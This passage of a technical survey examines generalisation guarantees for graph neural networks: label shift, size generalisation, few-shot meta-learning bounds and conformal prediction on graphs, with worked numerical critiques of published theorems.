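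The labels of known nodes can also change. *Chasing Label Shifters* (2026) measured the share of nodes whose labels changed from one snapshot to the next. The average was 2.6% for researchers' fields, 4.1% for whether a social media user reads mostly fake news, and 18.8% for listeners' favourite music genre. Repeating every listener's old label would therefore give the wrong answer for almost a fifth of them, and a transductive theorem for the old labels does not cover this error.

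More training on old data can even be harmful. In *When Can You Correct Distribution Drift in Temporal Graph Generation?* (2026), more training reduced a model's loss on the training period by a factor of 7.8 but increased its loss on the following period by a factor of 3.4. The paper argues that observing the new period without labels cannot correct the model. It studies the generation of evolving graphs, but the swapped topics in region B lead to a similar conclusion for node labels. New features and links can show that something has changed, but not what the new labels are.

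### Links in larger graphs

Training and test graphs can also differ in size. To study size alone, theorists often generate both graphs from one graphon, a function W(x, y) that gives the probability of a link between nodes at hidden positions x and y. To generate a graph of n nodes, they draw n random positions and link each pair independently with the probability given by W. The block model is a special case in which W depends only on the two nodes' groups. If W stays fixed, the average degree grows in proportion to n.

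*OOD Link Prediction Generalization Capabilities of Message-Passing GNNs in Larger Test Graphs* (Zhou, Kutyniok and Ribeiro, 2022) proves that as the test graph grows, a trained GNN's vector for each node approaches a fixed limit that depends only on the node's hidden position. With high probability, the largest difference between any node's vector and its limit is at most a constant times √(ln(2n/p)/n), where n is the number of nodes in the test graph and p sets the failure probability.

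This convergence is a problem for models that score a link from two separate node vectors. Zhou and colleagues give an example with three blocks. Nodes in the same block link with probability 0.55, nodes in blocks 1 and 3 link with probability 0.02, and nodes in block 2 link to nodes in either other block with probability 0.05. If blocks 1 and 3 have the same size and features, swapping them leaves the example unchanged, so their nodes have the same limiting vector. For a node in block 1, the model eventually gives a link to another node in block 1 the same score as a link to a node in block 3, although the first link is 27 times as likely.

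In a small graph, chance differences hide this symmetry. With equal blocks, a node in block 1 or 3 links to about 20.7% of all nodes, with a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage points in a graph of 1,000 nodes and 0.3 in a graph of 10,000. A GNN can learn to amplify such differences in its training graph, but they shrink as the graph grows. The problem would disappear if the two blocks had different features.

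Zhou and colleagues' remedy computes a vector for each pair of nodes. Pair (i, j) receives messages from pairs (i, z), where z is a neighbour of j, and from pairs (j, z), where z is a neighbour of i, all divided by the share of nodes that are neighbours of both i and j. In their simplest version every pair starts at 1, and the first layer gives

2 × (share of common neighbours) / (share linked to i + share linked to j).

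In large graphs with equal-sized blocks, this is about 0.49 for two nodes in block 1 and 0.04 for nodes in blocks 1 and 3. These values are already close to the true probabilities of 0.55 and 0.02, and they do not shrink as the graph grows. The true probabilities are a fixed point of the update, so another layer would leave them unchanged, but the proof does not show that repeated updates converge to them.

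The pair vectors converge at nearly the same rate, √(ln(2n²/p)/n), but the pair theorem requires much larger graphs. In the three-block example with equal blocks and p = 0.001, the condition on n holds from about 13,000 nodes for node vectors and about 20 million for pair vectors. The pair theorem also does not apply to sparse graphs, where most pairs have no common neighbour.

The experiments used far smaller graphs, with models trained on 1,000-node graphs from a similar block model. The test used equal numbers of links and non-links, and all the non-links were between the two interchangeable blocks. The table gives the average accuracy over 50 runs.

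| Model | Same graph | New graph, 1,000 nodes | New graph, 10,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE | 97.7% | 61.5% | 49.3% |
| GCN | 96.0% | 67.2% | 50.3% |
| GAT | 95.3% | 59.5% | 50.2% |
| GIN | 97.7% | 59.8% | 49.6% |
| Pair-based, learned | 97.0% | 97.0% | 96.9% |
| True link probabilities | 96.8% | 96.8% | 96.8% |

The node-based models fall to random guessing on the larger graph, as predicted, but most of the loss occurs on a new graph the same size as the training graph. GraphSAGE loses 36 points on that graph and another 12 when the graph is ten times larger. The models had apparently learned chance features of their one training graph that a new graph does not share.

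Zhou and colleagues' ranking results contradict their description of the node-based models as no better than chance on every measure. On the larger graphs, the GCN ranked 44% of the links within the top 100 when compared with all the test non-links. If these graphs were as dense as the three-block example, there were about 1,000 test non-links, and a random ranking would achieve about 10%. The theorem concerns decisions at a fixed threshold, so the models' scores can still contain some information useful for ranking. Ayday and colleagues list guarantees for GNN link prediction under general graphons as an open problem.

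### What it costs to change size

For node labels, convergence to a limit is helpful, because a model that gives nearly the same answers at all large sizes has nearly the same error. Keriven and Viegas use this to bound the excess risk on new graphs after training on a single large one, a case in which the tree-covering theorem gave nothing. Their bound is the sum of three parts:

- twice the transferability error, the largest difference between a predictor's expected loss at size n and its limit;
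- twice the estimation error, the largest difference between its loss on the training graph and its expected loss at size n;
- the approximation error, the gap between the best predictor in the class and the best possible one.

For a GCN on a graph with n nodes, random links and average degree D, the transferability error is of order 1/√D and the estimation error is of order √(ln n)/min(D, √n). The theorem requires D to grow at least as fast as ln n. If a network kept Cora's average of four links per node as it grew, neither error would shrink. The results cover graphs generated from hidden positions. Keriven and Viegas leave scale-free networks, which have a few very large hubs, to future work.

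*On Transferring Transferability* (Levin, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound for training on many graphs of one size. The bound improves with both the number of graphs and their size, provided the model changes continuously as graphs approach a common limit. *Any-Dimensional Learning by Sampling* (2026) proves faster rates and also covers worst-case error. *When Do Graph Foundation Models Transfer?* (2026) proves that, for smooth graphons, larger sampled graphs lie closer to the graphon, which is another argument for training on large graphs.

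Tahmasebi and Weber (2026), in *Dimension-Free Scaling Laws for Size Generalization*, study the lowest error any method can achieve when it is trained on N independent graphs with d nodes and must predict well at every larger size. They assume that exactly the same rule applies at all sizes. If the part of the rule that involves patterns of order above k shrinks like k^(−τ), the best possible worst-case error is of order (ln N / ln ln N)^(−τ). With τ = 1, going from a thousand training graphs to a million reduces this error by only about a third. If that part of the rule shrinks faster than exponentially in k, the error falls almost like 1/N.

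When learning at a single size, the error falls like N^(−τ/(τ + rd²)) for r features. Tahmasebi and Weber call the slow case exponentially harder than this, which is true for a fixed d and enormous N. At realistic sample sizes, however, the single-size rate is no practical improvement on the slow one. With d = 100 and r = τ = 1, the exponent is about −0.0001, so a million times as many graphs would reduce the single-size rate by only 0.14%.

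## Few-shot tasks on graphs

Test nodes can also belong to classes that had no labels in the training data. A few-shot node task provides a handful of labels for some new classes, and the model must sort other nodes into those classes. A 5-way 1-shot task has five new classes with one labelled node each. The labelled nodes form the support set, and the nodes to be classified form the query set.

This differs from ordinary learning with few labels, as on Cora, where the labelled papers cover every topic in the test set. A model would learn very little from five labels alone, so in a few-shot task it has to rely on what it learned from other classes. Meta-learning trains the model on many small tasks built from base classes, which have plenty of labels. A prototypical network, for example, learns node vectors for a classifier that averages the labelled vectors of each class and assigns each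 query node to the class with the nearest average. MAML learns initial weights from which a model can learn a new task in a few gradient steps.

Few-shot link tasks come in two forms. In the first, used in *Meta-Graph* (2019), the model trains on many graphs from one domain, then predicts the links of a new graph in which only a small fraction of the true links are known. The second form uses a knowledge graph, and what is new is usually a relation rather than a whole graph. The model receives a few triplets with that relation and has to complete others, as described in the survey *Meta-Learning with Graph Neural Networks* (2021).

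### A bound with two terms

Amit and Meir (2017), in *Meta-Learning by Adjusting Priors Based on Extended PAC-Bayes Theory*, prove a standard bound for meta-learning. It extends PAC-Bayes to two levels: the learner uses T training tasks to choose a prior over weights, then starts from that prior in each new task. Let m be the number of labelled examples per task. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected error on a new task is at most the average training error plus

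(1/T) Σ_t √( (D + D_t + ln(2Tm/δ)) / (2(m − 1)) ) + √( (D + ln(2T/δ)) / (2(T − 1)) ).

D measures how far the training tasks moved the learner from its initial choice of priors, and D_t measures how far it moves from the prior when it adapts to task t. The first term shrinks as the number of labels per task grows, and the second shrinks as the number of tasks grows. The table sets D and D_t to 0, the best possible case, and δ to 0.05.

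| Training tasks T | Labels per task m | Term for labels | Term for tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 1.24 | 0.07 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 1.45 | 0.01 |

For 5-way 1-shot tasks, the bound is vacuous for any number of tasks T. Its first term rises slowly with T because the proof uses a union bound over tasks.

The first term can be avoided if the training tasks have labelled query nodes, as they normally do. For a fixed prior, the error on a task's query nodes is an unbiased estimate of the error after adaptation. The ordinary PAC-Bayes theorem then applies with whole tasks as the samples, leaving only the term √( (D + ln(T/δ)) / (2(T − 1)) ), which is 0.07 for 1,000 tasks when D = 0.

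Few papers in this literature report numerical values for their bounds. *Generalization Bounds for Meta-Learning via PAC-Bayes and Uniform Stability* (2021) noted that existing theoretical work reported none. *Generalization Bounds For Meta-Learning* (2021) described its bound for a randomised variant of MAML as non-vacuous.

Amit and Meir assume that training tasks and future tasks are independent draws from one distribution. *Fast Rate Bounds for Multi-Task and Meta-Learning with Different Sample Sizes* (2025) makes the same assumption.

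### Twenty-five topics, however many tasks

CoraFull, a larger version of Cora, has 19,793 papers on 70 topics. *Dual-level Mixup for Graph Few-shot Learning with Fewer Tasks* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses 25 topics for training, 20 for validation and 25 for testing. The 25 training topics form 53,130 different sets of five, and there are vastly many ways to choose the labelled papers for each set, so thousands of training tasks are easy to generate.

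These tasks and the test tasks cannot plausibly come from one distribution. If every task took five topics at random from all 70, ten tasks would already cover about 37 topics on average, and 100 tasks would cover all 70 with a probability of about 96%, leaving none for testing. If instead there were far more topics than tasks, 1,000 training tasks would contain thousands of topics, not 25. *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation* (Setlur, Li and Smith, 2021) proves a general version of this argument and applies it to image benchmarks, which also keep training and test classes separate.

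The mismatch can change which method scores best. Setlur and colleagues built shoe-recognition tasks that all came from one distribution. A prototypical network scored 86.6% on them, and a method that fits a support vector machine to each task scored 85.1%. On miniImageNet, where the test classes are new, the support vector machine method did better, scoring 77.7% to the prototypical network's 76.2%.

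If the graph and the 25 base topics are held fixed, randomly generated tasks are independent draws. The bound based on query errors is then valid, but only for further tasks on the same 25 topics.

The guarantee can extend to new topics if we treat the topics themselves as independent draws. Shuffling the 25 topics and cutting the list into five groups of five gives five tasks with no topic in common, and averaging over all orders gives the average over all 53,130 sets of five topics. Hoeffding's argument for pairs of nodes therefore also applies here, with five independent tasks as the sample size. For a fixed meta-learner, the added term at 95% confidence is 0.55, whereas treating 1,000 tasks as independent would give 0.04. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 750 base topics.

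A simple example shows this loss. Suppose one topic in five is "hard", meaning that the model gets every paper on it wrong and every other paper right. The average error over all tasks from 25 random topics then has a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, the same as for five independent tasks. For 1,000 independent tasks it would be 0.6 points. If 14 of CoraFull's 70 topics are hard and the split is random, the difference between the error on test topics and the error on training topics has a standard deviation of 11 points, and generating more tasks does not reduce it.

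Even five is optimistic, because the graph connects the tasks. Papers on different topics cite each other, so tasks with no topic in common can still share neighbours. Tasks also reuse papers. If each task takes 15 papers from each of its five topics, 1,000 tasks make 75,000 selections from about 7,100 papers, so each paper appears in more than ten tasks on average.

In *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers*, Galanti, György and Hutter (2022) give a bound that depends on the number of classes instead of the number of tasks. They train one ordinary classifier on all the base classes, keep the vectors from its last hidden layer, and assign each example of a new class to the nearest class average. If each class's vectors lie close together compared with the distances between classes, even one labelled example is near the centre of its class. The bound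 assumes that classes are drawn independently, and it shrinks like one over the square root of the number of base classes, up to a logarithmic factor.

The constants are too large for the bound to be useful in practice. For 5-way tasks with 25 base classes, a two-layer network with 16 outputs, and norms and margin set to 1, the complexity term is about 1,070. It falls below 1 only with about 160 million base classes. Galanti and colleagues call their bounds typically loose and present them as a proof of concept. Their theorem also assumes independent examples within each class and ordinary ReLU networks, so it doesn't cover message passing.

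### Theorems for graph methods

*Graph Meta Learning via Local Subgraphs* (Huang and Zitnik, 2020) introduced G-Meta, which extracts the subgraph within h steps of each node and applies MAML to these subgraphs. Huang and Zitnik prove that ignoring everything outside the subgraph changes the node's vector only slightly. The ignored nodes' influence is at most a constant divided by d^(h+1), where d is the smallest geometric mean of the degrees along any path from the node to the most influential ignored node. With d = 4 and h = 2, the bound is the constant divided by 64. The theorem supports using subgraphs, but it doesn't bound prediction error. Huang and Zitnik also treat the subgraphs as independent, although those of nearby nodes overlap.

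The mixup paper does bound the generalisation gap. Its method, SMILE, creates extra nodes by averaging the vectors of two nodes in the same class, and extra tasks by averaging classes from two different tasks. For two classes, with T tasks and m query nodes per task, the gap is at most

2( √(νr/m) + r√(ν/T) ) + 3( √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)) + √(ln(2/δ)/(2T)) ),

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here r is the rank of the node vectors' covariance matrix, and ν limits the weights of the final linear layer. The main text gives no value for the bound. With 20 tasks, 50 query nodes and δ = 0.05, the last two terms alone add up to 1.49.

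SMILE doubles the number of tasks and query nodes, and the theorem includes the generated ones in T and m. This brings the sum down to 1.05, but the reduction is not justified, because mixed tasks contain no new labels and depend on the tasks they came from. By the same count, a million mixtures of two real tasks would make the terms in T almost vanish. In the experiments, accuracy first rose and then fell as SMILE generated more tasks. The argument that mixup also penalises large weights, and so reduces ν, does not depend on including generated tasks and nodes in T and m.

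Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Few-Shot Learning via Adaptive Spectrum Experts and Cross-Set Distribution Calibration*, propose GRACE, which decides for each node how far to smooth its features and how far to sharpen their differences from its neighbours' features. Their bound has the form

C₁√(ln T / T) + C₂ε + C₃( w + O(σ²) + O(1/√q) ),

where ε measures mistakes in that decision, w limits the Wasserstein distance between the support and query distributions, q is the number of query nodes and σ is a smoothing width. The constants are unspecified, so no one can calculate the bound. It also includes no training error, so it can at best limit the gap. The experiments set σ to 1, and the σ² term does not shrink with more tasks or more query nodes.

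*Advancing Graph Few-Shot Learning via In-Context Learning* (Guan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents VISION, a model that trains on pseudo-tasks and needs no base classes. To make a pseudo-task, VISION picks random nodes as stand-ins for class centres and groups each with the nodes whose features are most similar. The error on real tasks is at most the sum of the error on pseudo-tasks, a Rademacher term, and L times the Wasserstein distance between the features of pseudo-tasks and real tasks, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the features.

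For a fixed graph, pseudo-tasks are independent draws, so this approach satisfies the independence assumption, which tasks from base classes violate. The difficulty is now with the distance, which compares features but not labels. If papers with similar words often had different topics, the distance could be zero while the model failed on real tasks. Theorems of this kind usually include another term for such disagreement. The paper mentions this term and assumes it is small, but leaves it out of the inequality. The main text gives no value for the Rademacher term or the distance.

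*Enhancing Unsupervised Graph Few-shot Learning via Set Functions and Optimal Transport* (2025) also proves a bound on the gap. The bound depends on a limit on the weights, which supports penalising large weights.

None of these theorems accounts for tasks that share classes, nodes and neighbours on one graph, and a literature search found no bound that does. The closest tool comes from contrastive learning, which trains a model to give examples of the same class similar vectors. *Generalization Analysis for Supervised Contrastive Representation Learning under Non-IID Settings* (2025) allows training tuples to reuse examples and handles the overlap by regrouping, as above. *A Refined Generalization Analysis for Extreme Multi-class Supervised Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) extends this work to very large numbers of classes. The underlying examples must still be independent, so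 a version for graphs would also have to account for links between nodes.

### Links and pretrained graph models

The same search found no bound for few-shot link prediction. Tasks are most plausibly independent when each one is a separate graph. Huang and Zitnik's Tree-of-Life dataset has 1,840 graphs, and if they were independent, the added term for a fixed meta-learner would be only 0.03. But related species have similar protein networks, so graphs from different organisms may not be independent.

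When each task is a relation in one knowledge graph, the tasks share entities. For example, knowing that Paris is the capital of France is almost enough to know that Paris is located in France. Separating the message graph from the target pairs is also a problem when few links are known, because a link used in the message graph can't also be a target. If a new graph has ten known links and eight go into the message graph, only two linked pairs remain as labelled targets.

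*Learning Graph Foundation Models on Riemannian Graph-of-Graphs* (2026) reports that its pretrained graph model had the best accuracy on all its node datasets with one, three or five labels per class. For generalisation to a new domain, the relevant sample size is closer to the number of pretraining domains than to the number of nodes.

### Linear classifiers on pretrained vectors

A much simpler approach is to pretrain a GNN, freeze it and fit a linear classifier to the few labels of each new task. *Transductive Linear Probing* (2022) develops this method (TLP) and allows any pretraining method, including ones that need no base labels. *Supervised Graph Contrastive Learning for Few-shot Node Classification* (2022) does the same with an encoder that takes a subgraph around each node as input. The table gives accuracies that Liu and colleagues measured for SMILE and its competitors on CoraFull,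 with five new topics and five labels per topic.

| Method | 5 training tasks | 20 training tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypical network | 37.2% | 45.6% |
| MAML | 38.2% | 46.4% |
| G-Meta | 45.8% | 59.1% |
| Linear classifier (TLP) | 51.8% | 58.0% |
| SMILE | 66.3% | 72.6% |

The linear classifier beats G-Meta with five tasks and roughly matches it with 20, but SMILE is much more accurate than both. Every method improves with more tasks, though this is not clear evidence for the bounds' dependence on T. If each task's topics are chosen at random, five tasks cover about 17 of the 25 base topics and 20 tasks cover nearly all of them, so the gain may come from training on more topics. When SMILE trained on 20 tasks from a graph of clothing products instead, its accuracy on CoraFull was only 46.7%.

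On the same kind of task with larger training sets, the GRACE paper reports 62.4% for G-Meta, 71.4% for TLP and 81.6% for GRACE, while Guan and colleagues report 83.0% for VISION. The TLP figures should be treated with caution. For tasks with ten new topics, both papers list identical accuracies and standard deviations for TLP and another method, TENT, which looks like a copying error. All these comparisons also come from researchers proposing a competitor to TLP.

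Theory does not settle the choice either. *Is Meta-Learning Out?* (2025) compares bounds for meta-learning and for training on all base classes at once, and finds that meta-learning has the tighter bound under a condition on the number of classes. The condition holds easily in the paper's example, a collection of handwritten characters with 1,628 classes, but CoraFull's 25 base topics leave a much smaller margin. Even when the condition holds, a tighter upper bound does not imply a lower error.

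One theoretical advantage of a frozen encoder is that the transductive bounds for a fixed graph apply to the linear classifier if pretraining used no labels from the new classes and the support nodes are a random sample of the nodes in the task. But five labels give very little evidence about any single task. Even for a classifier fixed in advance, Hoeffding's term is 0.55. Testing the trained classifier on another 100 random nodes from the five classes would reduce the term to 0.12, but that requires 20 times as many labels as the task provided.

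## Coverage guarantees for individual predictions

The bounds so far limit an average error, so they don't indicate which predictions to trust. Conformal prediction, which Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the late 1990s, instead gives each node a set of labels that is guaranteed to contain the true label with probability at least 1 − α. Nodes with less certain predictions normally get larger sets.

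### Split conformal prediction

The usual version keeps some labelled nodes out of training and uses them for calibration. With 1,000 calibration nodes and α = 0.1, it works like this:

1. Train the model without the calibration nodes' labels.
2. Give each calibration node a score that is high when the model fits its true label badly, such as 1 minus the predicted probability of that label.
3. Sort the 1,000 scores and take the 901st smallest as the threshold.
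4. For a new node, output every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.85, a paper with predicted probabilities of 0.60 for neural networks, 0.25 for theory and 0.05 or less for everything else gets the set {neural networks, theory}.

The set misses the true label only if the new node's score is above the 901st smallest calibration score. If the new node is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,001 scores, the set contains the true label with probability 901/1,001, just over 90%. This is true for any model, but a bad model produces larger sets.

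With n labelled calibration nodes, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. For α = 0.1, this requires at least nine labelled calibration nodes. With only five, k is six, so there is no such score and the prediction set has to include every label.

### Why message passing does no harm

The coverage argument requires the scores to be exchangeable. *Uncertainty Quantification over Graph with Conformalized Graph Neural Networks* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) and *Conformal Prediction Sets for Graph Neural Networks* (Zargarbashi, Antonelli and Bojchevski, 2023) prove that a GNN's scores meet this requirement on a fixed graph, even though training uses the features and links of calibration and test nodes.

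If the graph, all the labels and the training nodes are fixed, the trained network doesn't depend on which of the remaining nodes are used for calibration, because training doesn't use their labels. Each remaining node therefore has a fixed score for its true label. If the calibration nodes are chosen at random from the remaining nodes, their scores are a random sample of these fixed scores, and the score of a random test node is equally likely to take any rank among them.

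This is the same argument used for fixed predictors on a random split, but here it covers a trained network without requiring a measure of the network's richness or stability. The network only has to treat calibration and test nodes alike. The guarantee would fail if an input feature marked the calibration nodes, or if the network were trained on their labels, which would make their scores too low.

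Huang and colleagues also derive the exact distribution of coverage across random draws. With 1,000 calibration and 1,000 test nodes, coverage has a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points around 90%. With 140 calibration nodes and a very large test set, the standard deviation is 2.5 points.

The 90% is the share of nodes covered, not the probability that a particular node is covered. Lunde, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Dyadic Regression Under Complex Missingness*, point out that the guarantee doesn't apply to a test node specified in advance. Suppose one paper's score is higher than 95% of the other papers' scores. With 1,000 calibration nodes, the threshold is almost always close to the 90th percentile, so this paper's prediction set almost never contains its true topic. About nine papers in ten are nearly always covered, and most of the rest are almost never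 covered. A guarantee for a node specified in advance needs further assumptions, such as that the network itself is random and its nodes are interchangeable.

### How large are the sets?

Coverage means little without set size. A procedure could reach 90% coverage on Cora without using the model, by assigning all seven topics to 90% of the papers and an empty set to the rest. Its prediction sets would contain 6.3 topics on average.

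Huang and colleagues measured both on eight graphs, with a GCN and a coverage target of 95%. Their baseline uses APS, a common score that adds up the predicted probabilities from the most likely label down to the candidate. Their method, CF-GNN, passes the GCN's predictions through a second GNN trained to make the sets small. It trains this second GNN on some of the calibration nodes and leaves those nodes out of the final calibration. The table gives the average number of labels per set.

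| Graph | APS | CF-GNN |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 3.80 | 1.76 |
| DBLP | 2.43 | 1.23 |
| CiteSeer | 3.86 | 0.99 |
| PubMed | 1.60 | 1.29 |
| Computers | 3.56 | 1.81 |
| Photo | 3.79 | 1.66 |
| CS | 7.79 | 2.95 |
| Physics | 3.11 | 1.16 |

CF-GNN's coverage was about 95% on every graph. An average of 0.99 on CiteSeer means that some of the sets were empty.

The reductions look impressive partly because the baseline is weak. GATS, which adjusts a GNN's probabilities but has no coverage guarantee, needed only 1.82 labels on Cora after Huang and colleagues used the test labels to tune it to 95% coverage. That tuning isn't possible in practice, but the result suggests that CF-GNN's main advantage over GATS is its coverage guarantee.

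Zargarbashi and colleagues' method, DAPS, is simpler. It mixes each node's score for a label with the average score of its neighbours, which helps under homophily. For a GCN on CoraML, a version of Cora, DAPS reduced the average set size by 0.50 labels compared with APS and raised the share of nodes with a single, correct label by 9 percentage points. It improved neither measure on PubMed. *Residual Reweighted Conformal Prediction for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) reports average set sizes for a GCN on Cora at roughly 95% coverage of 1.71 labels with DAPS and 1.63 with both CF-GNN and its own method.

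### Coverage for a class or a region

Average coverage can be high even if the prediction sets nearly always miss the true label for one group of nodes. If a topic with 5% of the papers never appeared in any set, 94.7% coverage on the other topics would still give 90% overall.

Huang and colleagues looked for groups of nodes with low coverage on Cora by finding the range of a node property where coverage was lowest. With a target of 95%, APS covered only 78% of the nodes in the worst range of PageRank and 81% in the worst range of betweenness, another measure of centrality. CF-GNN raised these figures to 94% and 95%, but no theorem guarantees this.

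For classes, a simple remedy is to compute a separate threshold for each topic from that topic's calibration papers. The rank argument then holds within each topic, even if someone deliberately labels 20 papers per topic. However, coverage is less precise, with a standard deviation of about 6 points for a topic with 20 calibration papers.

Guaranteeing coverage for every possible feature vector requires strong assumptions, so recent work aims for weaker guarantees. *GRAPHLCP* (2026) adapts the calibration to each node's surroundings. It had the highest average worst-case coverage of the methods compared, with slightly larger prediction sets than one of them. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) studies coverage within each community of a random graph, with an error term that grows as the community's share of the nodes shrinks.

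The coverage guarantee does not hold if the calibration nodes are a biased sample. In the earlier example of two unconnected regions with labels only in region A, suppose half of those labels are used for calibration. The model classifies every calibration paper correctly, so the threshold is as low as possible and each prediction set contains a single topic. Because the model misclassifies the "enzyme" papers in region B, coverage on the unlabelled papers is 72% instead of 90%.

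### When nodes arrive after calibration

In the five-paper example, adding a new paper f that cited c changed c's output from a clear "neuron" to a tie. If c had been a calibration node, its old score would be out of date. The threshold would come from scores on the old graph, while f's score would come from the new one.

In an early approach, *Distribution Free Prediction Sets for Node Classification* (Clarkson, 2023) proposed giving more weight to calibration nodes near the new node. On sparse graphs, there may be no calibration nodes nearby. Zargarbashi and colleagues found that, with 5.2% of CoraML's nodes used for calibration, the version using only direct neighbours could not produce a prediction set for 79% of test nodes.

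In *Conformal Inductive Graph Neural Networks*, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2024) recompute the calibration scores on the current graph before each prediction. This requires rerunning the message passing but not retraining the network. If nodes are equally likely to arrive in any order, the latest nodes affect calibration and test nodes in the same way, so the scores are exchangeable again. The coverage guarantee holds whether a node's label is predicted on arrival or at any later time, but not if one compares several of the node's prediction sets and keeps the best.

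Random graphs with this symmetry between nodes are either dense or empty, unlike most real networks. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski therefore also consider links that arrive in random order. Nodes with many links then tend to appear early and are too common in the calibration set, so the method weights each calibration score by one over the node's degree.

The table gives the distance from 90% coverage, in percentage points, for a GCN that predicts each node on arrival.

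| Graph | Nodes arrive: old scores | Nodes arrive: recomputed | Links arrive: old scores | Links arrive: recomputed | Links arrive: recomputed and weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoraML | 5.9 | 0.3 | 6.9 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| CiteSeer | 4.2 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| PubMed | 4.6 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| Coauthor CS | 4.1 | 0.4 | 7.8 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| Amazon Computers | 6.4 | 0.3 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 2.7 |

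Coverage was too high with the old scores. Under homophily, predictions improve as nodes gain neighbours, so a threshold from the sparser graph is too loose and makes the prediction sets larger than necessary.

The theorem for links does not hold as generally as stated, though, because weights of one over the degree are right only if the calibration links are a small share of all links. Suppose that 5,000 easy papers have ten links each, 1,000 hard papers are linked only in pairs, and half of all links arrive before calibration. The calibration nodes then include nearly all the easy papers and about 500 of the hard ones, and each group has a total weight of about 500. If the easy papers all have lower scores than the hard ones, a threshold at 90% of the total weight covers only 80% of the hard papers. Almost all the test papers are hard, so coverage is about 80% instead of the guaranteed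 90%.

### Correcting the threshold along the way

Real citation networks don't grow in random order. If each true label becomes known soon after the prediction, the threshold can adapt. Let q be the threshold, e_t equal 1 if the set at step t missed the true label and 0 otherwise, and η be a step size. The update is

q_{t+1} = q_t + η (e_t − α).

A miss raises the threshold and a hit lowers it slightly. Adding up N updates gives

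(share of misses) − α = (q_{N+1} − q_1) / (ηN).

The threshold can't drift far, because once it exceeds every possible score, the sets contain all labels, no true label is missed, and the threshold falls again. The right-hand side therefore shrinks as N grows, for any sequence of graphs and labels. But this guarantee is again only an average, so a procedure that gave nine of every ten nodes all the labels and the tenth none would also satisfy it.

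*Graph-Localized Coverage for Conformal Prediction on Inductive Graphs* (Xu, Lu and Giannakis, 2026) adds a local correction, so that a miss raises the threshold most for nodes with similar vectors. The method, GLocalCP, also enlarges the prediction sets where the network's predictions vary most under dropout. The table compares GLocalCP with DAPS and NAPS-U, a version of Clarkson's method, at a target coverage of 90%. CiteSeer has 6 topics and ogbn-arxiv, a large citation network, has 40.

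| Method | CiteSeer coverage | CiteSeer set size | ogbn-arxiv coverage | ogbn-arxiv set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAPS-U | 100% | 5.98 | 100% | 40.0 |
| DAPS | 73.4% | 2.15 | 86.5% | 6.2 |
| GLocalCP | 90.0% | 2.97 | 90.0% | 10.6 |

NAPS-U reaches its coverage by including almost every topic in its prediction sets. DAPS was designed mainly for a fixed graph, so its coverage shortfall here doesn't contradict its theorem.

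Xu and colleagues also prove that the share of misses approaches α around every point in the space of node vectors. The theorem requires their local average to give every node in the stream at least a fixed minimum weight, however distant the node is. The local average can therefore be close to α even in a region where the sets miss often. For example, suppose the sets miss half the time in a region with 5% of the nodes and 7.9% of the time elsewhere. If nodes outside the region count half as much as those inside, the local share of misses is 11.9%, close to the target of 10%.

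This kind of feedback isn't available when labels arrive late or never. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction for Temporal Graph Neural Networks* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2025) also studies graphs that change over time without assuming exchangeability.

### False discoveries among predicted links

For links, the prediction set can be {link}, {no link} or both. Zhao, Kang and Cheng (2024) brought conformal prediction to this task in *Conformalized Link Prediction on Graph Neural Networks*, and Xu and colleagues include two versions of that method in a comparison on seven graphs. The main test has ten non-links for every link, so always answering {no link} would give 90.9% coverage with one label per set. GLocalCP's coverage was 90.0%, with between 1.33 and 1.58 labels per set. Coverage, like error rates, therefore needs separate figures for links and non-links.

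Someone who pays for a laboratory test of each predicted link will care more about how many predictions are false. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false links among those predicted. Marandon (2023), in *Conformal link prediction for false discovery rate control*, keeps it below a chosen α in five steps:

1. Pick ℓ calibration pairs at random from the pairs known to have no link.
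2. Mark them as unknown and train any link predictor.
3. Score the calibration pairs and the m pairs whose status is really unknown.
4. Give each unknown pair a p-value, (1 + the number of calibration pairs that score at least as high)/(ℓ + 1).
5. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most αk/m, and predict links for the k pairs with the smallest p-values.

The last step is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. With 1,000 unknown pairs and α = 0.1, predicting 20 links requires the 20th smallest p-value to be at most 0.002. With ℓ calibration pairs, no p-value can be below 1/(ℓ + 1), so ℓ must be at least 499.

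Marandon showed only by experiment that the FDR stays below α. Blanchard, Durand and colleagues (2024) proved it in *FDR control and FDP bounds for conformal link prediction*. The predictor treats both calibration pairs and unknown non-links as unknown, and the calibration pairs are a random subset of the two groups combined, so the scores of the two groups are exchangeable. Hiding a non-link doesn't change the adjacency matrix, so the message graph is the same whichever pairs are used for calibration, which avoids the difficulty that hidden links caused for the earlier bounds.

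The proof assumes "double standard sampling", which means that every true link has the same chance of being recorded, and so does every non-link, though the two chances may differ. Suppose instead that biologists had recorded non-links only between species that share no neighbours, while all the unknown pairs share a neighbour. A predictor that counts common neighbours would give every unknown pair the smallest possible p-value. With enough calibration pairs, the procedure would predict a link for every unknown pair, however few of those links were real. A citation database poses a bigger problem because it records no non-links to calibrate with.

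Marandon tested the method on a food web with 48 species and 221 feeding links. Two prey species often share predators without eating each other, so counting common neighbours predicts links badly. A fixed cut-off on that count failed to control the FDR, but the conformal version controlled it. The test was easy in one respect. Marandon hid only half as many non-links as links, so predicting a link for every unknown pair would have given an FDR of one third.

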